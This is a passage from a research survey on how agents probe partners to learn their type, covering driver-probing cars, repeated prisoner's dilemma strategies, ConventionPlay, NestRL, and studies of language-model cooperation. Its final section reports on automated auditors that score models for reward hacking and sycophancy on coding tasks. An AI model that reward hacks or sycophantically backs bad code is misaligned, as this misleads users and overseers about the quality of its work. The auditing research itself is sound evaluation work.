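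Suppose, for illustration, that an attentive driver slows down after a nudge with probability 0.9 and a distracted driver with probability 0.2. If the car considers both types equally likely, a nudge lowers the entropy by 0.40 bits on average. With λ equal to 1 and a nudge that reduces the task reward by 0.3, the car should nudge. Once the car is 95% sure that the driver is attentive, the same nudge would lower the entropy by only about 0.09 bits on average, so the car should stop testing.

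The researchers tested the method with eight people aged 21 to 26, who drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant encountered both the probing car and a passive car, which acted only to avoid collisions and updated its belief from whatever it observed. Participants drove with each car once while paying attention to the road and once while playing a game on a phone.

On average, the cars gave "attentive" a probability of 0.66 when the driver was attentive and 0.34 when the driver was distracted. These figures combine the probing and passive cars, so they do not measure the benefit of probing. In a separate comparison, the probing car gave the correct state a higher probability than the passive car did for both kinds of driver. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

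The direction of this result is convincing, but the p-values probably overstate its certainty. The comparison of attentive and distracted drivers has an F statistic of 3,080, which is extremely large for a study of eight people, perhaps because the analysis treated successive moments of the same drive as separate observations. The passive car was also a weak comparison, because it stayed where it was at the intersection. A car trying to get across would have interacted with the driver anyway and might have learned a good deal without deliberate probing.

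The probing car adjusted its tests as it learned. When the driver was distracted, the car returned to its own lane, braked less, or backed away from the intersection. This limits the immediate danger but doesn't undo any effect the test has already had on the driver.

The car's calculation assumes that the driver's state stays fixed throughout the encounter. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong because a defensive driver might become more aggressive when the car probes them. Suppose the car begins with even odds between defensive and aggressive, nudges the driver, sees them slow down, and raises the probability of "defensive" to 0.9. The entropy of its estimate has fallen by 0.53 bits. If the nudge also turns 30% of defensive drivers aggressive, the probability that the driver is defensive now is only 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the entropy about the driver's present state has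 fallen by just 0.05 bits.

The car would have information about what the driver was like before the nudge, but almost none about what the driver is like after it. In Moore's machine, by contrast, the observer learned the present state but could not work out the starting one.

The user study could not show whether probing changes drivers, because the experimenters told each driver whether to be attentive or distracted. If a participant looked up from the phone when the car swerved towards them, the study would still have classed them as distracted, and a correct estimate that they were now attentive would have counted as an error. The study also did not test whether people accept being probed.

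A designer could include these changes in the driver model by adding the probability that each manoeuvre alters each kind of driver. The car would then aim to reduce its uncertainty about the driver's state after the manoeuvre. To estimate those probabilities, the designer would have to measure drivers' behaviour before a probe and again some time after it.

### Which partners are safe to test

Testing a tit for tat player is much safer than testing a grim trigger player. A tit for tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the observer's previous move. If the observer defects once and then returns to cooperation, the partner also defects once and then cooperates again. The observer gets 5 points, then 0, then 3 in every later round, which is worth 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3. Compared with cooperating throughout, the observer loses only 0.7 points by testing tit for tat this way,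 but loses 16 by defecting against a grim trigger player.

Suppose the partner is either an unconditional cooperator or a tit for tat player. The observer can defect in the first round, cooperate in the second while it sees the response, and then choose the best plan for that partner. Against an unconditional cooperator, this yields 5 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 50 = 48.2. The test raises the observer's expected payoff if the probability of an unconditional cooperator is above 1/27, or about 4%. When the alternative was a grim trigger player, the threshold was 44%.

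The behaviour metric also barely changes when the partner returns to its earlier state after a test. In a 100-round game with a single test in the first round, the tit for tat player's cooperation rate is 0.99.

A partner that never recovers is still safe to test if the observer can restart it. The observer could defect against one copy of a grim trigger player, discard that copy, and cooperate with a fresh one. The rule-based Hanabi players in the 2020 experiment ignore earlier games, so they effectively restart with each deal, and a bad test can spoil at most the current game. For other partners, a restart has to erase everything the test changed, including any record of the observer that the partner keeps between games, and nobody can do this with a human driver.

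A permanent change can also help the observer, as the early hint to the timid Hanabi player does, though it uses one token. After that hint, nobody can measure how the player would have behaved in that game without it. This matters much less to an observer that wants a good score than to a researcher studying the player's habits.

An observer may not know whether a partner will return to cooperating after a defection until it has defected. Tit for tat and grim trigger players both cooperate until the observer defects, and both defect in the next round. They differ only in the round after that, if the observer has gone back to cooperating, and by then a grim trigger player will never cooperate with it again.

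Suppose the partner has a 10% chance of being an unconditional cooperator and otherwise follows tit for tat or grim trigger. The observer defects once, then cooperates until it can tell which partner it has. This plan yields 48.2 points with an unconditional cooperator, 29.3 with a tit for tat player and 12.3 with a grim trigger player. It beats cooperating forever only if the probability of a grim trigger player is below about 7%. The observer has to estimate that probability before it first tests the partner, using evidence such as records of similar players' games or tests on copies.

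## Agents trained to probe: ConventionPlay and NestRL

Whether a probe is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of partner is. A designer can train an observer by reinforcement learning with a mixture of partners, instead of giving it these probabilities, so that it learns to probe if probing raises its average score. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) did this in *ConventionPlay*, with tasks that allow several conventions, some worth more than others, and Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) did it in *NestRL*, with the game Overcooked. Neither team programmed its agent to probe or rewarded it for gathering information.

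### Sorting players into conventions

ConventionPlay starts by training fixed partners, players that each follow a single convention. It trains them in self-play from different random starting points, 40 for one task and 30 for each of two others. It then pairs these players with one another and records the scores in a cross-play matrix. Two players that follow the same convention score well together and get similar scores to each other when paired with any other player, so their rows in the matrix are similar.

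Sriraman and colleagues tried two ways of finding the conventions in this matrix. One applies spectral clustering, the algorithm that Ni and his co-authors used to group pairs of cooks, to the rows. The other, matrix factorisation, finds numbers that approximately reproduce the scores:

score(i with j) ≈ Σ zᵢ(c) × w(c) × zⱼ(c), summed over all conventions c.

Here zᵢ(c) measures how far player i belongs to convention c, from 0 to 1, and w(c) is the score of two players that both follow it. The researchers assign each player to the convention where its z is highest. Suppose the conventions are languages, and two English speakers score 10, two French speakers score 6, and a mixed pair scores 0. The formula assumes that any two followers of a convention work well together. This fails if the players need different roles and nothing in the task determines who should take which.

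Neither method uses a behaviour metric, so it doesn't matter if a player's habits change from partner to partner. A row of the matrix is like a set of readings from a panel of partners, but it contains scores instead of hint rates. Scores can't separate players that act differently but score alike, and Sriraman and colleagues consider this reliance on scores a primary limitation of their approach. They also had to specify how many conventions to look for.

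To check that the groups were useful, the researchers built a game with four conventions that all gave the same reward. Two of the conventions contained one action each, another contained two and the last contained six. Self-play mostly produced players that followed the six-action convention, so an agent trained with those players got little practice with the others. The researchers then trained a second agent with the same players but drew partners from each convention equally often. It scored up to 40% higher than the first when its partners were spread evenly over the four conventions.

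### Why the mix of partners makes probing pay

An agent trained only with fixed partners learns to follow. Its partners never change their convention, even when it is a poor one, so the agent does best by recognising the convention and adopting it. It will also follow an adaptable partner into a poor convention, because it never trained with a partner that would have followed it into a better one.

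Sriraman and colleagues therefore add adaptive partners to the training. They train each one with fixed players from a random set of at least two conventions, but never all of them, so it becomes a follower that knows some conventions and not others. The final agent trains with both fixed and adaptive partners. Nobody tells it which kind of partner it has, but its network has a memory, so it can use the partner's earlier moves to decide what to do.

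What the agent should learn depends on the mix of partners, as an invented example shows. A game lasts 20 rounds. The partner starts with a convention worth 0.4 points a round, which the agent recognises at once, but the best convention is worth 1 point a round. An adaptive partner switches to the best convention after the agent has played it for three rounds, while a fixed partner never switches.

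| Agent's plan | All partners fixed | Half fixed, half adaptive | All partners adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the partner at once | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Try the best convention for three rounds, then follow if the partner has not switched | 6.8 | 11.9 | 17.0 |
| Play the best convention throughout | 0 | 8.5 | 17.0 |

Probing loses 1.2 points with a fixed partner and gains 9 with an adaptive one, so it raises the average score if more than about 12% of partners are adaptive. If all partners are adaptive, the agent never needs to learn to give in.

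Some adaptive partners can follow the second or third best convention but not the best, so the agent has to work its way down the list. If every adaptive partner could follow every convention, the agent would only ever have to try the best one. In a game from an earlier workshop paper on the method by Sriraman and colleagues, players must meet at a landmark. The agent headed for the most valuable landmark, then for the second most valuable, and its adaptive partner changed course to join the agent.

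### Results with adaptive and fixed partners

The researchers tested the agent in three tasks. In the repeated matrix game, two players choose from eight actions in each of 20 rounds and have to match. In point mass rendezvous, two players steer points across a plane and have to meet at one of six landmarks. In Task-Relay, two players build an object by one of five sequences of tools. Only one player can hold the object at once, and changing tools takes time, so a player should get its next tool ready while the other is working.

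The table gives average scores for versions in which every convention has a different value. The adaptive partners are new to the agent. ConventionPlay's scores are from the version that uses spectral clustering. "Best rival" is the highest score among five existing training methods, two of which the researchers ran in two versions. Many of these partners cannot follow the best convention, so no agent could score 100 with them.

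| Task | ConventionPlay, adaptive partners | Best rival, adaptive partners | ConventionPlay, fixed partners | Best rival, fixed partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | 52.63 | 48.12 | 36.56 | 37.44 |
| Rendezvous | 66.11 | 53.73 | 60.58 | 56.49 |
| Task-Relay | 53.66 | 14.45 | 44.70 | 44.26 |

ConventionPlay has its largest lead with adaptive partners in Task-Relay, where agents that have only learned to follow can get stuck making non-committal moves while each waits for the other to choose a sequence. The best rival there was Fictitious Co-Play, and all the others scored below 9. The size of the lead is uncertain because Fictitious Co-Play's score had a standard deviation of 24 points across five training runs, and the version of ConventionPlay that uses matrix factorisation averaged only 32.38.

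In the matrix game, the closest rival with adaptive partners was a version of CoMeDi, a method that trains players to be incompatible with one another. It scored 48.12 with adaptive partners but only 29.00 with fixed ones. An agent that leads well but seldom follows would produce this pattern.

Sriraman and colleagues drew the adaptive partners in the table from the same sampling procedure they used for training, which probably favours their agent. They also wrote some adaptive partners by hand. In the matrix game, a handwritten partner repeats a default action until it sees the agent play one particular other action, then plays that action for the rest of the game. With the handwritten partners, ConventionPlay led by 36.64 to 27.88 in rendezvous and by 58.60 to 24.80 in Task-Relay, but by only 17.24 to 15.91 in the matrix game.

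When all conventions gave the same reward, it did not get the highest score with the hand-written partners in any of the three tasks. In Task-Relay, it scored 70.79, while Fictitious Co-Play scored 76.91. It was also slightly behind with the sampled adaptive partners in rendezvous, by 93.46 to 94.43. Steering a partner towards a different convention has no benefit in these versions, so an agent that immediately follows its partner's convention does at least as well.

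The agent loses some points by probing fixed partners. In the matrix game, when its partner was committed to the least valuable convention, ConventionPlay spent 3 to 6 rounds on other actions before adopting that convention, while most of the other agents settled on it within 1 to 3. Sriraman and colleagues put the overall loss at 0 to 5% when conventions differ in value, though the table shows a loss only in the matrix game.

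That loss looks larger when the researchers express each score as a share of the most anyone could achieve with that partner. On this measure, ConventionPlay reached 86% with fixed partners in the matrix game, and Fictitious Co-Play reached 95%. ConventionPlay has most reason to probe when its partner's convention is worth little, so it loses few points in those rounds but a large share of what was possible. The loss also exceeded 5% in the version of Task-Relay where only some conventions differ in value. ConventionPlay scored 74.28 there, and the best rival scored 81.31.

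The workshop paper covers two of the tasks, with three training runs per method, and also reports self-play scores. In the matrix game with unequal payoffs, Sriraman and colleagues found that ConventionPlay achieved 75% of the possible score with adaptive partners, the highest of four methods, but 60% with a copy of itself, the lowest. SyKLRBR trains each level of a hierarchy with all the levels below it. It scored highest in self-play, at 92%, but lowest with adaptive partners, at 59%, so choosing the method with the best self-play score would have meant choosing the worst one for adaptive partners.

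### NestRL's nested levels

Biswas and colleagues built a similar hierarchy in a kitchen with three recipes. Each recipe needs one ingredient from each side of a divider that the cooks cannot cross, so the two cooks have to choose the same recipe without talking. A game lasts 40 steps, and a pair plays five games in a row.

Level-0 cooks follow hand-written rules, and each makes a single recipe. Level-1 cooks train with all three level-0 cooks and so learn to follow any of them. The level-2 agent trains with ten level-1 cooks. Unlike ConventionPlay's final agent, it never trains with fixed partners.

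The researchers freeze each level before they train the next, because agents that learn together can develop signals that only they understand. Agents that Biswas and colleagues trained together succeeded in every game with their training partners but in only 19% of games with partners from other training runs. The level-2 agent's success rate was only 13.5 percentage points lower with unfamiliar partners than with its training partners.

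Level-1 cooks learned to wait, committing to a recipe after their level-0 partner in 85.5% of games. Two cooks that both wait may never start, and the level-2 agent learned to go first. With unfamiliar level-1 cooks, it committed first in 79.6% of games, and when it did, the other cook's first ingredient belonged to the same recipe 84% of the time. Agents trained only with level-0 cooks committed first in between 23% and 46% of games.

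The level-2 agent succeeded in 82% of games with unfamiliar level-1 cooks, while the same type of network trained only with level-0 cooks succeeded in 63%. Biswas and colleagues also trained five other designs with level-1 cooks. All five improved, and two outperformed NestRL's own design, reaching 87% and 92%. These results suggest that the benefit comes mainly from the training partners.

Biswas and colleagues also asked 25 people to play ten games with the level-2 NestRL agent and ten with PACE, an existing method that the researchers had trained only with level-0 cooks. The teams delivered a dish in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). Over the five games of a round, the success rate rose with NestRL but changed little with PACE. On seven-point scales, participants felt less rushed with NestRL (4.92 against 6.64) and rated it more adaptive (4.42 against 2.56). They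 also rated it more proactive, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The study is encouraging because people may adapt in ways that level-1 cooks do not. But it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the training partners, since PACE also did much better with level-1 cooks once it had trained with them, reaching 83%. The agent also didn't have to find out what its partner could do, because every participant could make every recipe. It could succeed by choosing a recipe and leading.

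### Probing with an ingredient

Biswas and colleagues built a larger kitchen with six recipes, where leading is not enough because the level-2 agent cannot see what its partner is able to make. Each level-1 cook belongs to one of three types and can make only that type's two recipes, which share no ingredients with the other four. The level-2 agent succeeded in 77% of games, while five other designs, trained only with fixed partners, succeeded in 28% to 41%. An agent built on the language model GPT-6.1 with no training on the task succeeded in 89% of games in the smaller kitchen but only 33% in this one.

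The agent probes by picking up an ingredient, which it can undo, before it makes the irreversible move of putting one on the shared plate. The partner took a median of 12 steps to pick up an ingredient of its own type after the agent picked up one that suited the partner, and 29 steps after the agent picked up an unsuitable one. When its first ingredient was unsuitable, the agent switched to a suitable one in 61% of cases. In 95% of the games in which the agent put an ingredient on the plate, that ingredient was suitable.

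A single reaction provides only moderate evidence. Partners reacted within ten steps in 32% of games after a suitable ingredient and in 11% after an unsuitable one, so a suitable ingredient makes a quick reaction about 2.9 times as likely. If an agent had a one in three chance of having guessed the right type, a quick reaction would raise that chance to about 59%. The agent should therefore wait for more evidence, and it usually did. In 97.5% of the games in which it used the plate, its partner had already picked up or chopped a suitable ingredient.

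The agent's first ingredient was suitable in 87% of games, far more than the one in three expected from guessing. The agent probably remembered its partner from earlier games in the round. If it guessed in the first of five games and remembered the partner's type in the other four, it would choose correctly in (1/3 + 4)/5, or 87%, of games. The exact match may be a coincidence, but if the agent chooses before its partner has moved, it must be using some memory of earlier games.

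If suitable first ingredients come mostly from later games in a round, the partner has also had time to learn what the agent tends to do. Some of the difference between reaction times of 12 and 29 steps may then come from this familiarity and not from the ingredient. Comparing only the first games of each round would remove the problem.

When the agent's first ingredient was unsuitable, probing rarely led to success in the same game. The agent succeeded in 21% of the games in which it switched and in none of the others, or about 13% overall. Much of the benefit of probing may therefore have come in later games with the same partner. The agent also probed when its partner never moved and so gave it nothing to react to. It picked up an ingredient in every such game and tried more than one type in 56% of them.

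### Choosing a joint strategy or measuring a style

ConventionPlay and NestRL both probe their partners to choose a joint strategy. This choice requires information about which conventions the partner can follow, but not about how the partner plays with a copy of itself, which neither agent estimates.

ConventionPlay also deliberately steers its partner's behaviour. In the workshop paper, Sriraman and colleagues distinguish this from methods that try to influence how a partner learns. They treat the partner's policy as fixed but able to follow several conventions, so steering changes the partner's behaviour but not its policy.

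One of the hand-written partners in the matrix game plays A by default and switches to B once the other player plays B. Two copies of this partner play A throughout, so the share of rounds on which it plays B is zero in self-play. With the agent, the share depends on the order in which the agent tries its options. If the agent plays B in the first round, the partner plays B in the remaining 19, a share of 95%. If the agent tries three other actions first, the share is 80%. The gap between 0 and 95% would be a large error for an observer trying to look up its partner's self-play niche, as in the Hanabi experiment of Canaan and colleagues, but it is a success for ConventionPlay.

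Suppose another partner always plays B. Its self-play behaviour is the opposite of the first partner's, but if B is the best convention either of them can follow, the agent should play B with both. Once it has played B, it has no reason to find out which of the two partners it has, or which worse conventions a partner can follow.

The same problem would affect a record of the recipes a level-1 cook makes with NestRL. When the level-2 agent led in the three-recipe kitchen, the cook's first ingredient usually belonged to the recipe the agent had chosen. The record would therefore mostly reflect the agent's preferences.

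An agent of this kind could learn a partner's self-play style indirectly if it recognised a player whose self-play games had been recorded. During training, part of ConventionPlay's network learns to predict which training partner it is playing with. But a stranger has no recorded games to consult, and the training partner it most resembles may have a quite different self-play style.

### Partners that no learner can be sure of handling

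Both agents do well with partners that resemble the ones they trained with. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no learner can guarantee cooperation with every adaptive partner. They compared the learner's long-run average score with what it would have scored by playing the best single action from the start. The shortfall is the learner's adaptive regret, and a reliable learner would reduce it to zero with any partner.

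This is impossible with partners that never forgive a mistake, since a single test can do lasting harm. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider only forgiving partners. With a forgiving partner, a learner that commits to an action for good will eventually average as much as if it had played that action from the beginning, whatever happened before. This remains impossible even when all partners are forgiving.

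Their proof uses a game in which both players choose from N actions and score 1 point if they match and 0 otherwise. Take N = 10, and suppose first that the learner always settles on one action eventually. The partner plays at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. It then rewards only the action this learner was least likely to settle on, playing it whenever the learner played it in the previous round and otherwise continuing at random. The learner has at most about a 10% chance of having settled on that action, and with any other it averages 0.1 points a round. The rewarded action would have earned 1 point a round in the long run, so the learner's regret is at least about 0.8.

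A learner that never stops exploring fails for a different reason. The partner knows the learner's algorithm, so it can predict roughly how long the learner will keep playing its current action. The partner plays at random for that long, then starts to match. Any action would eventually earn 1 point a round if the learner kept playing it, but the learner nearly always switches before the matching starts and averages about 0.1. If the learner tests each action for longer, the partner waits longer too.

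Some learners settle in some games and explore for ever in others. By combining the two arguments, Loftin and Oliehoek show that for N of at least 3, every learner has some forgiving partner with which its regret is at least

½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²,

where δ can be any small positive number. The bound is about 0.32 for ten actions and approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

The result means that no rule for how long to test a partner works with everyone. A partner that doesn't respond may be unable to follow a convention, or it may need a longer test. This can happen even with ordinary partners, such as those using fictitious play, which Loftin and Oliehoek discuss. In fictitious play, a player responds to how often its partner has chosen each action so far. If actions A and B are equally valuable, such a player needs to see three rounds of B after two rounds of A before B becomes the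 more common action. After 100 rounds of A, it needs 101. A probe of 3 to 6 rounds, like those of ConventionPlay, could therefore succeed at the start of a game and fail later with the same partner.

The theorem covers the worst case, in which the partner is designed to defeat one particular learner, so it doesn't estimate how often probing will fail with partners that people are likely to meet. For learners that may or may not settle, the partner used in the proof might also be uncomputable, meaning that no computer could run it. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could succeed with every computable forgiving partner.

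One response is to assume that partners adapt for a reason. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest a hierarchy in which each player's policy is a best response to some belief about players at lower levels. ConventionPlay and NestRL train with partners of this kind, and Biswas and colleagues cite the impossibility result as a motivation. Their experiments show that agents can learn to work with partners in such a hierarchy, but they provide no guarantee, even for those partners.

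Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, look for conditions that would allow one. They use a broader form of regret, in which the comparison strategy can respond to past play and change over time. If players can react to the whole history without restriction, worst-case total regret grows in proportion to the length of the game. The researchers show that learning requires limits on the players' memory and on how much the comparison strategy changes, and give algorithms that work under further assumptions, such as that opponents change their strategies slowly.

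A probe can have lasting effects even on a partner with a short memory. Liu and colleagues point out that an early move can alter the other player's response, which then becomes part of the history that shapes later moves. For example, the hand-written partner that switches from A to B could remember only the previous round and play B whenever either player had just played B. A single B from the agent would then keep it playing B for the rest of the game.

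## Language models whose measured cooperation depends on the other player

A language model, a program that writes text in response to a prompt, can play a repeated game if the prompt gives the rules and lists the earlier moves. Elif Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4 this way in a study released in 2023 and published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 stopped cooperating after its partner defected once. Its cooperation rate, like that of a grim trigger player, would therefore depend heavily on whether and when its partner defected.

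Researchers have since published cooperation rates for many newer models. These rates depend on the prompt as well as the partner. A model may follow different policies with different prompts, so the measured player is the model together with its prompt.

### How newer models respond to a defection

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Ten of these games measure cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt gave the number of rounds, usually ten, and used neutral labels such as J and F for the options.

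Most of the newer models retaliated immediately. In the round after a partner's defection, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 4.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 4.8% and Gemini 3 Flash 0.3%. Some smaller models, such as GPT-4o Mini (18.3%) and Ministral 14B (24.1%), were more lenient. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%).

Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders and compares them to grim trigger players. But a tit for tat player would also have a low cooperation rate after its partner defects, so the comparison holds only if the models keep defecting once their partner cooperates again.

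Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of the rounds that followed a partner's cooperation. Some of those rounds also came after an earlier defection, and one of its partners moved at random, so Opus 4.6 probably does resume cooperating after a defection. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 77.5%, but it always defected in the tenth round, so part of the shortfall isn't a response to earlier defections. If its partners cooperated equally often in every round, defecting only in the last one would give a rate of 8/9, or 89%.

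### Comparing models that met different partners

Affonso's main result is that cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Opus 4.6. But these two models played different partners. GPT-5 Nano was one of 16 mostly cheaper models that played one another, copies of themselves and a set of scripted players, while Opus 4.6 was one of nine more advanced models that played only the scripted players.

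Affonso also reports how many rounds followed each kind of move, so the rates can be recalculated for a common mix of situations. The last two columns of this table come from that calculation, which leaves out the first round because there is no earlier move to respond to.

| Model | Cooperation after partner cooperated | Cooperation after partner defected | Share of rounds that followed cooperation | Overall rate | Rate with an even split |
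|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 72% | 68% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 62% | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 56% | 46% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | 50% | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 31% | 1% | 2% |

Affonso found that Anthropic's more capable models cooperated about 30 percentage points more often than its cheaper Haiku models, and suggests that Anthropic's training makes the more capable models more cooperative. In the table, Opus 4.6 leads Haiku 4.5 by 31 points overall, but by only 12 when both respond to an even split of cooperation and defection. Most of the gap is therefore associated with differences in how their partners behaved.

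The true gap isn't necessarily 12 points. A tit for tat partner cooperates more with a model that cooperates more, so Opus 4.6 partly created its own favourable mix of partner moves, and the even split removes that effect too. The calculation also assumes that a model responds only to its partner's last move.

GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation rate describes the model fairly well, because it hardly ever cooperated, whether its partner had just cooperated or defected. Opus 4.6's rate depends much more on its partners. If only 31% of its rounds had followed a partner's cooperation, as GPT-5 Nano's did, it would have cooperated about 32% of the time.

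### Playing with copies and with other models

Most of the 16 models that played one another cooperated with other models about as often as with copies of themselves, or less often. A model's self-play rate was therefore usually close to its highest rate of cooperation with other models. Each pair played only five games of the standard prisoner's dilemma, so the rate for any single pair is imprecise.

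Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found a much sharper contrast. They paired four open models in every combination for 50-round games and measured each pair's distance from mutual defection, which equals 2p if both players cooperate at the same rate p. When the prompt asked only for a move, Llama-3-70B and two Qwen2.5 models cooperated in every round of self-play (a distance of 2), while Llama-3-8B cooperated in about 2% of rounds (a distance of 0.04).

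The larger models also kept cooperating with one another, but their cooperation collapsed when they played with Llama-3-8B. Pairing each model with a copy of itself could not have revealed this, because neither copy ever defected.

Even how often a model cooperated with its copy depended on the prompt. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos asked the models to reason step by step, Llama-3-70B went from always cooperating to almost never cooperating. The larger models also no longer cooperated in every round when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

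The amount of history in the prompt can matter just as much. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds the prompt included. In one game, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99.1% of the time with one past round, 58.9% with ten and 25.3% with 80. Gemma-3-12B cooperated almost every time in the same game, regardless of the number of rounds included.

Cooperation may also depend on whether the partner stays the same. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with people over 100 rounds. People cooperated more when they kept the same partner than when partners changed, while the models on the whole cooperated slightly less when they kept the same partner. A rate measured with one lasting partner may therefore be a poor guide to how a model treats a series of strangers, and we can't tell from human results whether that rate will be too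 high or too low.

Testing each model with both a copy of itself and a fixed set of other players would expose some of these differences. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tests four models this way, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each plays ten-round games with its copy and with four scripted players, one of which always defects.

Researchers can also ask a model to describe its strategy in words. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), researchers convert these descriptions into computer programs and enter them in a tournament. A researcher can restart such a program and test it with any partner. But a model might not follow the strategy it describes if it had to choose each move itself.

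### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

A model's cooperation can also change with the description of its partner in the prompt. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) studied this with a 20-round public goods game. In each round, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. Each point contributed earns both players 0.8 points, so contributing raises the pair's total but lowers the contributor's own score.

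In the first experiment, GPT-4o played with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played with Qwen3. In some games, the models were told they were playing with "another AI agent". In others, each was told, falsely, that it was playing with itself. A model could also be told to prioritise collective welfare or its own payoff, or be given no such instruction.

The second experiment used the same pairs with reworded prompts, which no longer asked the models to explain each choice or reminded them every round who their partner was. The table shows how much average contributions changed, in points per round, when the prompt said the partner was the same model. Both players had the same instruction in these games.

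| Model | Experiment | Collective welfare | No instruction | Own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | First | −2.25 | +0.51 | +2.98 |
| | Second | −0.47 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | First | −0.44 | +0.47 | +3.25 |
| | Second | −0.26 | +0.18 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | First | −1.10 | +0.19 | +1.96 |
| | Second | +0.35 | −0.17 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | First | −2.83 | +0.11 | +2.64 |
| | Second | −0.08 | −0.40 | −0.63 |

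In the first experiment, all four models contributed less when told to pursue collective welfare and more when told to maximise their own payoff. Long and Teplica suggest that a model told to cooperate may become wary of defection when it thinks its partner reasons as it does. But the models rarely mentioned playing against themselves in their explanations, so there is little evidence for this.

In the second experiment, these changes were weaker but kept their direction in GPT-4o and Sonnet 4. All three of Llama 4's changes reversed direction, as did two of Qwen3's, although Long and Teplica say that the experiment preserved the changes in a weaker form. The average size of the change fell from 1.8 points to 0.4 across all combinations of instructions, including those that gave the players different instructions. The effect of naming the partner therefore depends heavily on the rest of the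 prompt.

The first round gives the clearest evidence that the description of the partner matters, because neither player has seen the other move. In the first experiment, every model except Llama 4 changed its opening contribution by 2 to 3 points. In later rounds, each model was also responding to a partner whose contributions had changed. Changing the description for only one player and scripting the other's contributions would separate the effect of the description from the effect of the partner's behaviour.

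In a third experiment, each model played with three real copies of itself. When the prompt asked for collective welfare, telling Sonnet 4 that the other players were copies raised its contributions by up to about 2.5 points. In both earlier experiments, the same information had lowered them. Playing with real copies could explain the difference, but so could the larger group.

Models can also form their own beliefs about a partner from its moves. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) proposes a way to track these beliefs during a prisoner's dilemma. After each sentence of a model's reasoning, the researchers estimate how likely the model thinks it is that its partner cooperates unconditionally, and how likely the model itself is to defect. Comparing the two estimates could show whether the model's belief changes before its planned move does.

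### Teams of language models in Hanabi

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models in Hanabi, mostly in teams of two to five copies of the same model. A minimal prompt gave the state of the game and what each player knew directly from hints. A fuller prompt added the remaining possibilities for each card, advice on strategy and an instruction to calculate probabilities.

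The prompt changed how some models played. With the minimal prompt, o4-mini discarded cards only when the team had no hint tokens left, but it discarded more often with the fuller prompt. Its teammates were copies of o4-mini that got the same prompt, so it may have been responding partly to their new behaviour. Changing the prompt for one player at a time would show how much of the difference came from that player's own instructions.

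Ramesh and colleagues tested mixed teams, but with only one pair of models. They put one copy of Grok-3-mini with one to four copies of o4-mini, using a third prompt that made the models keep their own notes on the game. Teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points out of 25, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored between the two.

The researchers call this preliminary evidence that language models cope better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained by reinforcement learning do. A single pair is too little to establish this, and some trained agents also do well with unfamiliar partners. For example, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, trained an agent that reads the game as text and can work with agents that cannot work with one another.

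The scores also don't show whether o4-mini hinted or discarded differently when playing with Grok-3-mini. A mixed team could score about midway between the two models' self-play scores even if both models played quite differently than in self-play.

### Auditors as partners

Developers also use language models to test other models' behaviour. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), automated auditing agents helped test Claude Opus 4 before its release. In Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, an auditor model invents a situation, writes the user's messages to the target model, and makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use. A separate judge then scores the target's behaviour. Because the auditor creates almost everything the target responds to, it controls far more of the target's situation than a Hanabi partner controls of a player's.

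In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of auditor matters. They tested two target models on coding tasks with two auditors, running 20 audits for each combination. The behaviours they scored included what are here called reward hacking (using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task) and sycophancy (supporting a bad code change because the user insists). Scores ranged from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest).

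| Behaviour | Auditor | Score of DeepSeek V4 Flash | Score of Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Sycophancy | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Sycophancy | Grok 4.5 | 7.4 | 2.4 |

If we split these scores into actor, partner and pair effects, the choice of auditor accounts for 94% of the variation in reward hacking but 1% in sycophancy. The choice of target accounts for 3% and 88%, respectively. There were only two auditors and two targets, so these shares could change a lot with more models. Still, they show that the auditor's effect can depend heavily on which behaviour is measured.

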